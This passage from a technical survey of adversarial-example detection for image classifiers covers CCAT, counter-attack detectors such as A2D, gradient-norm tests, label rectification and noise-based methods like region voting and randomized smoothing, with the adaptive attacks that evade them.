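| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |
| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |

In the L2 row, the threshold was more useful with the SVM than with the small network, because the SVM made high confidence hard for the attack to reach. The attack evaded detection by the small network with an average confidence of 97%, so the threshold rejected only 5.5% of its images. Against the SVM, its average confidence was only 69%, and the threshold rejected 54%.

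The SVM is hard to attack partly because it hides its gradient. When σ is small, f hardly changes unless c is very close to a stored code, and the rounding removes most of the remaining gradient. Lu and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation and count it as a strength. But because the gradient is masked by design, the low success rates may reflect the difficulty of finding undetected adversarial examples more than a lack of them. An adaptive attacker would also aim for a low probability ratio, which the attacks tested don't seem to have done.

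### The probabilities of the other classes

Pang and colleagues looked at the classes that the network did not predict. They divide each of these probabilities by their total, so that the results qᵢ sum to one, and compute the entropy:

non-ME = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The name is short for non-maximal entropy. With ten classes, this entropy is highest, at log 9 = 2.20, when the other nine classes are equally probable.

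Suppose a network gives an ordinary image a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the nine others. An attacker who moves the image straight to the boundary with one wrong class might end with 0.46 for each of those two classes and 0.01 for each of the remaining eight. Non-ME then falls from 2.20 to 0.73. To keep it at 2.20, the attacker has to raise all nine wrong classes equally, but then all ten classes tie at the boundary and the confidence is only 0.1. An adversarial image close to the boundary therefore has either a low non-ME or a very low confidence.

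This requires a network that, on ordinary images, spreads the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. Pang and colleagues train one with reverse cross-entropy. The training label is 0 for the correct class and 1/9 for each of the others, so the network learns to give the correct class the lowest logit. At test time they flip the sign of every logit, so the correct class has the highest. This did not reduce accuracy. A ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 7.02%, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training.

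The detector uses kernel density, which measures how close an image's representation in the last hidden layer is to those of training images in the predicted class. Pang and colleagues say it carries information about both confidence and non-ME. The table gives the AUC of all three measures on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and training | Confidence | Non-ME | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.502 | 0.953 |
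| Carlini-Wagner, reverse training | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner with κ = 10, ordinary training | 0.000 | 0.288 | 0.754 |
| Carlini-Wagner with κ = 10, reverse training | 0.002 | 0.536 | 0.918 |

Reverse training did not improve detection by confidence against the κ = 10 attack, and detection by non-ME was barely better than guessing. The improvement came from kernel density.

Pang and colleagues also added kernel density to the attack's objective. On CIFAR-10, 88% of the resulting images had a kernel density at least as high as that of the median training image, so a detector would have to reject about half of the training images to catch them all. Reverse training did force the attack to change the images more, raising the root-mean-square change per colour value from 1.26 to 3.89 steps out of 255. Pang and colleagues regard the noise as visible and the images as therefore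 not strictly adversarial. But the usual L-infinity limit allows a change of 8 steps in every colour value, so many of these images may still count as valid attacks by other researchers' standards.

### The training target in CCAT

These detectors mostly take the classifier's confidence as they find it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train the network to have low confidence on adversarial examples so that a threshold can reject them. Their method, CCAT, is a form of adversarial training with a different label. Standard adversarial training keeps the correct label at full strength throughout the budget. CCAT uses

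ỹ = λ · y + (1 − λ) · u, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

where y gives the correct class a probability of 1 and u gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Without a perturbation, λ is 1 and the target is the correct label. At the edge of the budget λ is 0 and the target is uniform. The constant ρ sets how fast the target changes, and Stutz and colleagues use 10.

With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, a perturbation of 0.003 gives λ = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The target for the correct class is then 0.349 + 0.651/10 = 0.414.

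| Perturbation | Share of the budget | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.0075 | 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The target probability for the correct class falls very quickly. It is already below one half at a perturbation of 0.003, which is smaller than one of the 255 steps in a colour value. With ρ = 1, the target at that perturbation would still be 0.91.

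Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and leave half of them unchanged.
2. For each image in the other half, search within the budget for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Measure the size of that perturbation and compute λ and the mixed label.
4. Add the cross-entropy on the attacked images, with their mixed labels, to the cross-entropy on the unchanged images, with their correct labels.
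5. Update the weights.

At test time, the detector rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. The dangerous examples are therefore those with high confidence in a wrong class, and the training attack in step 2 searches for them. Ordinary PGD instead lowers the probability of the correct class, which could lead to a point that CCAT would reject anyway because all the classes are equally likely there.

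Customized Adversarial Training also softens labels as the perturbation grows, but its target for the correct class falls only to about 0.72 at the full budget, and it doesn't reject any inputs.

### Why low confidence might extend beyond the budget

Standard adversarial training requires high confidence in the correct class up to the edge of the training budget but doesn't constrain predictions beyond it. That confidence can't continue in every direction, because the image will eventually look like another class. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples often appear just outside the budget.

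A uniform prediction doesn't have this problem, since it is reasonable almost anywhere between the classes. CCAT's steep target also makes the prediction nearly uniform well before the edge of the budget, so a network that continues this pattern past the edge will stay uncertain. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this by blending an MNIST image of a 2 into one of a 7. CCAT's confidence fell quickly and stayed low between the two digits, while a network with standard adversarial training was confident throughout. The training loss doesn't enforce low confidence outside the budget, though, so it has to be tested.

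The softer labels should also help clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues prove this for two points of different classes that are exactly ε apart, where an attack can move each point onto the other. In standard adversarial training, both labels then occur at both points, so the model can do no better than predict the more common class everywhere. If the rarer class makes up 30% of the data, the error rate is 30%. In CCAT, a point moved by the full ε has a uniform label, which favours neither class, so the label of the unattacked point determines the prediction and the error is zero. Real images of different classes are usually further apart, but CCAT also had higher clean accuracy in the experiments. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1% without rejection, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training on the same mix of attacked and unchanged images.

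### CCAT's original evaluation

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right. They then define a robust error that takes rejection into account:

robust error = (images with an accepted and misclassified version within the budget) / (images with any accepted version within the budget)

If 950 out of 1,000 images have at least one accepted version, and 380 of those have an accepted version that is misclassified, the robust error is 380/950 = 40%. Rejecting an attacked image does not count as an error under this measure.

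Their main attack uses PGD to maximize the highest probability of any wrong class, the same objective as in training. It takes a step only if the step improves the objective, and otherwise reduces the step size. It runs for 1,000 iterations from ten random starting points and from the original image. They added six other attacks, most of them black-box, and kept the most confident mistake for each image.

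The table compares the robust error of CCAT and standard adversarial training, both with a confidence threshold. Both networks trained only on L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03 (about 8/255). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values that change.

| Attack and budget | CIFAR-10, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | SVHN, CCAT | SVHN, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
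| L-infinity, 0.03 | 68.4% | 62.7% | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 53.1% | 88.4% |
| L2, 2 | 52.2% | 98.4% | 29.0% | 99.4% |
| L1, 24 | 58.8% | 98.4% | 31.7% | 99.5% |
| L0, 10 | 23.0% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 73.6% |

On MNIST, when the L-infinity budget rose from 0.3 in training to 0.4 in testing, CCAT had a robust error of 11.9%, compared with 100% for standard training. CCAT also rejected every example of random noise optimised for high confidence, while the standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 75%.

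The experiments gave good support to the claim that low confidence extends beyond the budget to other norms and, on SVHN and MNIST, to larger L-infinity perturbations. On CIFAR-10, they gave almost no support for the claim at larger L-infinity perturbations, because both networks failed on more than 90% of images.

On SVHN, the best single run of an attack gave CCAT a robust error of 23.6%, but all 84 runs together gave 39.1%. For standard training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But different runs broke different images, so further attacks will probably break more.

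### A stronger attack on CCAT

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retrained CCAT with the original settings and attacked it separately towards each wrong class. They used three step sizes, with 200 iterations per run, and kept the best result. They report the share of images that the classifier gets right without an attack and for which the attack finds no misclassified input that the classifier accepts.

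The first column of figures below is 100% minus the robust error that Stutz and colleagues published. It is only roughly comparable with the other columns, because the two groups used slightly different measures, and Chen, Raghuram and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Published, all attacks | Retest, original PGD attack | Retest, new attack |
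|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 31.6% | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, about 16/255 | 7.6% | 38.2% | 8.8% |
| SVHN, about 8/255 | 60.9% | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, about 16/255 | 46.9% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.1% | 85.3% | 75.5% |

The new attack's results differed most from the published ones on SVHN. At the doubled budget, CCAT's accuracy fell from the published 47% to 9%, and adding AutoAttack lowered it to 5.5%. The original evaluation was nearly right on CIFAR-10, where its full set of attacks had already lowered accuracy to about 8%. The new attack lowered it to 8.8%, compared with 38.2% under just one of the original attacks.

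Standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold did better than CCAT in most of these tests. It scored 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 10.5% at 16/255, and 46.1% and 11.8% on SVHN. The exception was MNIST at 0.4, where it scored 0% and CCAT scored 75.5%. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues used only L-infinity attacks, so they didn't retest CCAT's large advantage under other norms. The original attacks under those norms also searched for high confidence without trying each wrong class in turn, so I expect the published figures are somewhat optimistic.

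The threshold itself added little to standard training. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under attack from 47.6% to 50.0% and rejected 13% of ordinary test images, including many that the classifier would have got wrong.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) suggests one reason CCAT's confidence might be unreliable. Training adjusts the probability of the correct class, but the detector uses the highest probability, which on a misclassified input belongs to another class. The paper proposes training an extra output that corrects the confidence towards the probability of the correct class. In tests by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, this method scored 48.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly less than standard training with a plain threshold.

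### The cost of rejecting slightly changed images

Rejecting an input can cause problems. If a car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over, which may be what the attacker wants. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore also count a rejection as an error when the perturbation is smaller than a set fraction of the attacker's budget.

CCAT does very badly on this measure, as its steep training target would suggest. With the limit at 5% of the budget, or 0.4/255, its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.3% to 100%. For every test image, the attack found either a tiny perturbation that made CCAT reject the image or a larger one that CCAT accepted and misclassified. The error of standard adversarial training with a threshold rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%.

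## Detecting an attack by attacking the input again

Confidence depends on the scale of a network's logits as well as on the distance to the decision boundary. A defender can avoid this problem by estimating the distance directly. The detector runs an attack of its own, called a counter-attack, on every incoming input:

1. Classify the input.
2. Attack it until the predicted class changes, and record the length of the perturbation or the number of steps.
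3. Reject the input if that number is unusually small. Otherwise, return the original prediction.

The counter-attack doesn't need the correct label, because it only has to change the classifier's own prediction.

### What the attacker has to pay

Suppose a natural image lies 0.40 from the boundary, like the point (1, 1) in the linear classifier from the first section. A minimal attack moves it 0.42, which leaves it 0.02 beyond the boundary. The counter-attack then has to move it only about 0.02 to change the class back, so a detector with a threshold of 0.10 flags the image.

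| Input | Distance moved | Distance from the boundary | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 0 | 0.40 | Accept |
| Minimal attack | 0.42 | 0.02 | Reject |
| Attack that allows for the detector | 0.50 | 0.10 | Accept |

An attacker who knows the threshold can still succeed by moving the image 0.50. The defence therefore forces the attacker to change the image more, but doesn't rule out an attack. Unlike a confidence threshold, it requires the same extra change whatever the scale of the logits.

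If the distances were exact, the attacker would have to move the image by at least its original distance to the boundary plus the threshold, whatever the boundary's shape. The straight line from the natural image to the attacked one must travel at least 0.40 to leave the original class, and it must end at least 0.10 past the last boundary it crosses. A curved boundary can increase the total distance required.

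But a counter-attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary, which makes the detector accept an input that it should reject. An attacker can therefore also look for a point near the boundary where the counter-attack works badly, for example because the gradient there is almost zero. Reaching such a point could take a perturbation smaller than 0.50.

### A proof for the Carlini-Wagner attack

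Worzyk and Kramer proposed counter-attacks in 2018 on the strength of experiments. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, then proved that the idea works against the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack under certain conditions. They consider the version of the attack with κ = 0 and a large weight on changing the class. The argument has four steps:

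1. If the attack's step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough, it converges to a stationary point x*, where the gradient conditions for a minimum of its objective hold.
2. If the attack succeeds, x* lies on the decision boundary. Past the boundary only the size of the perturbation still counts, so the attack can always lower its objective by moving back towards the natural image.
3. If the attack ends within a distance ε of x*, a counter-attack from there never gets further than 3ε from x*. Whenever it strays to between 2ε and 3ε away, its next step brings it closer again.
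4. The counter-attack's perturbation is therefore at most eight times the distance from the attacked image to x*. This shrinks to zero as the first attack runs longer, while natural images almost never lie exactly on the boundary. The AUC approaches 1.

The third step relies on the fact that ReLU networks divide the input space into flat-sided cells and compute linear logits within each cell. All the cells within 3ε of x* must touch x*, the gradient of the margin must not vanish in any cell, and the edges of the cells must not coincide with the decision boundary. The counter-attack must also take small steps, give enough weight to changing the class, and stop as soon as the class changes. Rottmann and colleagues expect the conditions on gradients and cell edges to hold for almost any network trained in the usual way.

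The theorem explains why a better minimum-norm attack is easier to detect. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses a positive κ and stops further from the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues left that case for future work, and they don't claim that the counter-attack is impossible to bypass. The proof also doesn't give the number of iterations a real network needs.

They first tested the theory on two-dimensional points, using a network of eight hidden units, small enough to check the conditions. Detection became perfect within 2,048 iterations of the first attack. The counter-attack stayed within 3ε even when the condition on neighbouring cells failed.

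They couldn't check the conditions on CIFAR-10, where they used the attack's default settings with 1,000 iterations for both attacks. The table gives the results when the attacker and the defender use the same norm.

| Norm | AUC | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.919 | 94.5% | 15.2% |
| L2 | 0.991 | 96.3% | 4.2% |
| L-infinity | 0.963 | 98.4% | 16.3% |

They apparently chose the thresholds on the same images, which would make the detection figures slightly too high. On ImageNet, the AUC for L2 was 0.960. The counter-attack can use a different norm from the original attack. An L0 counter-attack reached an AUC of 0.997 against L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, the highest figure in the study. The main practical drawback is that every incoming image, attacked or not, needs a full run of a slow attack.

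### Counting steps instead of measuring length

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) count the steps a counter-attack takes. Their method, A2D, grew out of measurements with CLEVER, which estimates the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction by sampling gradients around the input. On CIFAR-10, the average CLEVER score was 0.385 for natural images, 0.0005 after the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.033 after the basic iterative method (BIM). After FGSM it was 0.274, not much lower than for natural images, because a single large step can carry an image well past the boundary.

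CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, which is far too slow for a detector. A2D instead uses the number of iterations an ordinary attack needs to succeed. Zhao and colleagues chose four attacks: the L-infinity and L2 versions of BIM; JSMA, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible; and the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class. FGSM was unsuitable because it always takes one step.

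A2D can turn the step count into a decision in two ways. If the defender has examples of attacked images, it finds the 100 stored images with the most similar step counts and takes a majority vote between attacked and natural. If the defender has only natural images, it computes

z = (steps − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for natural images, after a transformation if the counts don't follow a normal distribution. It rejects the input if z is below −1.28, a threshold chosen to reject 10% of natural images. A combined version runs all four attacks and accepts an image if at least two of the detectors accept it.

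The table gives the AUC with BIM as the counter-attack.

| Attack to detect | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.976 |
| JSMA | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| DeepFool | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.987 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

On another CIFAR-10 network, with other attack settings, the AUC was 0.998 for Carlini-Wagner but only 0.712 for FGSM. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this network, which was only 80.3% accurate, was so easy to attack that even natural images took few steps to attack.

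The false positive rates are high for a practical system. With thresholds set to match an earlier detector, the BIM version detected 93.0% of attacks on CIFAR-10 but also rejected up to 26% of natural images. On ImageNet, it detected 95.2% of attacks and rejected 10.4% of natural images. The step count was also a very coarse measure on ImageNet, where attacked images needed one query on average and natural images needed four.

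On CIFAR-10, attacked images took 14 queries on average and natural ones took 65, so most of the computation goes into natural images. The detector can save some of it by stopping at the threshold, which was 35 queries here, because an image passes if its prediction hasn't changed by then.

### A2D against an attacker who knows about it

Zhao and colleagues considered one way around A2D in which the attacker adds a penalty for a low step count to the attack's objective. They dismissed this as infeasible without testing it, because the count has no useful gradient and a gradient-free attack would have to run the whole counter-attack at every step. This difficulty doesn't guarantee security, since Tramèr and colleagues circumvented another detector that counts attack steps, although that one rejects inputs that need too many steps rather than too few.

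The attacker could also raise κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which moves the image further past the boundary. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 100 images from each dataset, using undefended networks.

| κ | CIFAR-10, steps to change the class | CIFAR-10, L2 perturbation | MNIST, steps to change the class | MNIST, L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.52 | 10.4 | 1.91 |
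| 4 | 17.2 | 0.67 | 20.3 | 2.11 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 0.82 | 31.3 | 2.32 |

On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation multiplied the number of steps by almost 18. If the trend continues, a κ of about 9 would reach the CIFAR-10 threshold of 35 steps with a perturbation of a little over 1. This is a rough estimate, because the networks and settings may differ, but it suggests that an attacker could get past A2D on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation two to three times the usual size. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a test of A2D alone in that setting.

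They tested A2D on MNIST without adversarial training, with κ from 0 to 20 and L2 perturbations of up to 8.4. A2D caught every attack up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. They combined it with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, and rejected images that differed too much from their reconstruction. The autoencoder missed 21% of attacks at κ = 0 but none at κ = 20, so the combination caught every attack.

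This is good evidence that the detectors complement each other, since one catches small perturbations and the other large ones. It is weaker evidence for A2D alone, because the tests stopped at the value of κ where A2D began to miss attacks. In the example Zhao and colleagues show, the perturbation at κ = 20 was only about twice as long as at κ = 0, which would leave much of the 8.4 unused.

The CIFAR-10 test applied A2D to a network with PGD adversarial training and limited the attacker to an L2 perturbation of 1.6. Without A2D, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, on 21% at κ = 10 and on none at κ = 15 or higher. A2D detected all the attacks at κ = 0, reducing the success rate to 0%. With both defences, the success rate was at most 3% for any κ tested.

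Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the image, and A2D makes the attacker go past it, so both use up the same limited perturbation. But the attack used one κ for all images. A stronger attacker would search for the smallest κ that gets each image past the detector and count an image as broken if any setting worked. κ also controls the lead in logits rather than the distance or the number of steps, so the attack targeted A2D only indirectly. The 3% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

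*EagleEye* (2018) reports a similar result for another detector that relies on attackers keeping their perturbations minimal. Attackers who kept perturbing an image after its class had changed, to make it look more robust, needed much larger distortions. Some of these attempts failed even when the limit on distortion was raised.

### Using the gradient at a single point

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) detects attacks without running a counter-attack. The method starts from an estimate like DeepFool's first step, which divides the rise in loss needed for a mistake by the length of the loss gradient. The loss depends on the correct label, which the detector doesn't have, so it uses only the gradient of the network's outputs and rejects an input if that gradient is too large.

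This measures the slope rather than the distance, but it can still reveal an image near the boundary because probabilities often change fastest there. In the linear example, the gradient of the probability of class A has length 0.52 at the natural image and 1.25 on the boundary. The length falls again on the other side, to 0.23 at (0.4, 0.2), where the classifier predicts the wrong class with 95% confidence.

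On a CIFAR-10 network, a threshold of 2.45 gave these results:

| Images | Rejected | Median L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6% | – |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Carlini-Wagner, modified to evade detection | 22% | 0.81 |

The 96% for PGD is consistent with the weak PGD results in the previous section. Finlay and colleagues ran each attack only until the image was misclassified, so PGD also stopped near the boundary.

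The evasive attack adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. It avoided detection 78% of the time, but the median L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 0.31 to 0.81. This exceeds the L2 budget of 0.5 commonly used for CIFAR-10, so the detector could be useful against an attacker with that budget. However, a perturbation of 0.81 spread over the whole image is a root-mean-square change of 3.7 steps out of 255 per colour value, which may still be hard to notice.

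Evading the detector could also be easier than 0.81 suggests. The attack penalised the gradient of the loss, while the detector measures the gradient of the outputs. An attack that penalised what the detector measures might evade it more often or with a smaller perturbation.

### Recovering the original label

A car that detects an attack on a stop sign still has to identify the sign. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) therefore attack a detected image again until the classifier's prediction changes, and return the new class as their estimate of the original.

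The method works if the nearest boundary is the one the attacker just crossed. If δ is a minimal perturbation, a small step in the direction −δ restores the original class. The defender doesn't know δ, but the gradient direction that lowers the wrong class's score is often roughly that of −δ. The second attack can be FGSM with a line search, BIM or DeepFool, and doesn't have to match the attacker's method.

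Morimoto and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. The method recovered the correct label in at least 91% of cases for every combination, and in more than 99% for most. It also recovered at least 97.9% of the correct labels for attacked recordings of ten spoken commands.

The second attack needed only a very small perturbation. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.196, and a second run needed only 0.003. LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time without using gradients, produced perturbations averaging 5.76, but DeepFool then needed only 0.019 to change the class again. An adversarial image can therefore be far from the original and still very close to the decision boundary.

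The second attack doesn't have to retrace the attacker's path, because it only needs to reach the region of the correct class. On ImageNet, after an attack called HopSkipJump, the path back was almost perpendicular to the direction of the original image, but the method still recovered more than 99% of the labels.

Targeted attacks are harder to undo, because the nearest boundary may lead to a class that is neither the original nor the target. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 labels that DeepFool recovered. The targets are the classes that the network ranked second, third and fifth for the original image.

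| First attack | Untargeted | Target ranked second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.8% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 99.4% | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.1% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 82.8% |
| JSMA | 99.4% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 99.1% | 96.6% | 27.1% | 12.2% |

For FGSM aimed at the fifth class, the result is hardly better than the 11% expected from guessing among the nine other classes. These perturbations were very long, with an average length of 9.2. Rottmann and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Their counter-attack returned 99.94% of images to the original class after untargeted attacks, but only 73.32% after targeted ones.

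All these figures assume that a detector has picked out the attacked images and passes on only those. Morimoto and colleagues also tested the method together with A2D, which doesn't meet this assumption. The table shows the results with DeepFool as the second attack, averaged over FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

| Dataset and A2D's counter-attack | Attacked images detected | Attacked images given the correct label | Natural images that A2D accepts |
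|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 99.9% | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 95.3% | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary attack | 77.5% | 74.5% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet, BIM | 99.3% | 98.0% | 87.6% |

If A2D wrongly flags a natural image that the network had classified correctly, the image always gets a wrong label from the second attack instead of being rejected. If 100 out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were attacked, the JSMA version would give the correct label to about 90 of them and change the labels of about 1,400 natural images. The method would do more harm than good unless attacks were common or the detector had a much lower false positive rate.

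The experiments also didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector or the second attack. Such an attacker could exploit the correction. If the attacker moves the natural image from the first example 0.31 towards the boundary, the classifier still gets it right. But the image is now only 0.09 from the boundary, so the detector flags it and the second attack pushes it into the wrong class. This move is smaller than the 0.40 needed to fool the classifier with no defence.

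*ATAC* (2025) presents a similar attack on its own defence, which corrects attacked inputs to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack deliberately triggers the correction while optimising for a wrong final answer.

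## Detecting an attack with random noise

A counter-attack searches for the boundary in one chosen direction, usually with gradients. A defender can instead add random noise to the input many times and record how the classifier's output changes. This needs only forward passes through the network, so masked gradients don't affect it. An input that an attacker has moved just past the boundary should change class under noise far more often than an ordinary input.

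### Why noise reveals a nearby boundary

Suppose a defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value of a linear classifier. Only the part of the noise that is perpendicular to the boundary can change the class. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the input has. An input at distance d from the boundary therefore changes class with probability

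Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t.

| Distance to the boundary | Class changes, σ = 0.5 | Class changes, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2.3% | almost never |

With σ = 0.5, a hundred noisy copies are more than enough to tell a distance of 0.1 from a distance of 1, but telling 0.02 from 0.1 takes closer to a thousand. The right amount of noise depends on which distances the defender wants to tell apart.

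Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same relation in reverse. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, with noise of σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away from the image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54. So the classifier is correct after 99% of random changes of about that length, even though a change less than a twentieth as long would fool it if it pointed straight at the boundary.

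Neural networks roughly follow this relation. Ford and colleagues used PGD to estimate distances for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most test images were near the line that the linear formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with larger distances than predicted.

The formula is less reliable for a single image. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies fell into one wrong class, from which the formula predicts a distance of 0.246. An attack reached that class at 0.189, but another attack found a different wrong class at 0.024. The share of noisy copies that change class measures how much of the surrounding space belongs to other classes, and a thin region of another class can be very close to the image without taking up much of that space.

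### Region-based classification

In a linear classifier, noise changes the class less than half the time, so a majority vote among noisy copies always returns the original prediction. Deep networks can behave differently around adversarial examples. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took an MNIST image of a 0 and used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make a network classify it as each of the nine other digits. They then made 10,000 noisy copies of each adversarial image, changing every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the adversarial images, the network classified the majority of the copies as a 0, which suggests that these images were in small regions of the wrong class, mostly surrounded by the right one.

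Region-based classification replaces the network's prediction for an input with a majority vote of its predictions at random points in a hypercube centred on that input. It is meant to correct attacked inputs instead of rejecting them. To choose the size of the hypercube, the defender enlarges it step by step until the vote becomes less accurate than the plain network on held-out ordinary images, then goes back one step. A larger hypercube forces an attacker to move the input further past the decision boundary, but if the hypercube is too large, it also includes regions of other classes around ordinary images.

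With the vote, the network kept its accuracy on clean images. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which had always succeeded against the plain network, now succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong also tested an attacker who knows about the vote and lengthens each perturbation without changing its direction. Doubling the length raised the success rate on MNIST to 64%. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) reports that the best such attack on CIFAR-10 made its perturbations 2.8 times as long and succeeded 85% of the time.

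Lengthening a perturbation is inefficient, because the direction that reaches the boundary soonest is not necessarily the best one for moving well past it. He and colleagues instead searched directly for the smallest perturbation that keeps an image misclassified after small shifts in several random directions. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST, plain network | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, plain network | CIFAR-10, vote |
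|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| FGSM | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Attack that allows for shifts | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The vote corrected most of the minimal perturbations but hardly any of the FGSM ones, which tend to end well past the boundary. The new attack defeated the vote almost completely. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations had to be only 37% longer on average than the minimal ones, with an L2 length of about 0.25, half the usual budget. On MNIST, they had to be about twice as long.

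### Looking further than the hypercube

He and colleagues then asked whether their own adversarial examples differed from ordinary images in a way the vote did not detect. They moved away from each CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 random directions and recorded the distance at which the prediction first changed and the class it changed to.

Minimal adversarial examples were very close to the boundary in most directions, with the original class on the other side. The new examples were farther from the boundary, far enough that the vote still misclassified them, but typically not as far as ordinary images. They also tended to have fewer different classes around them than ordinary images did.

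A small neural network trained on these measurements could tell the new examples from ordinary images. On MNIST, it missed 7.2% of the new examples and rejected 9.6% of ordinary images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it missed 1.2% and rejected 3.6%. But it had to be trained on the right kind of attack. When He and colleagues trained it on minimal perturbations alone, it missed 74% of the new examples on MNIST. Measuring one image could also take 70 seconds.

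They didn't attack this detector, and left open whether an attacker could produce examples whose surroundings look more like those of ordinary images.

### A vote with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses a similar vote but has a provable robustness guarantee. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier as returning the class its base network is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that class has a probability above one half, no perturbation below a certain L2 norm can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

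The guaranteed length is the distance that the linear formula gives for the same probability. With σ = 0.5 and a probability of 97.7%, the length is 1. It shrinks to zero as the vote approaches a tie. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change within this distance, so a wrong answer can have one too. The base network also has to be accurate on noisy images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of forward passes.

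### "The Odds are Odd"

A vote ignores everything about the noisy copies except their predicted classes. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measure how noise changes the logits, which can reveal an attack even when the prediction stays the same. If y is the predicted class and i is another class, their statistic is

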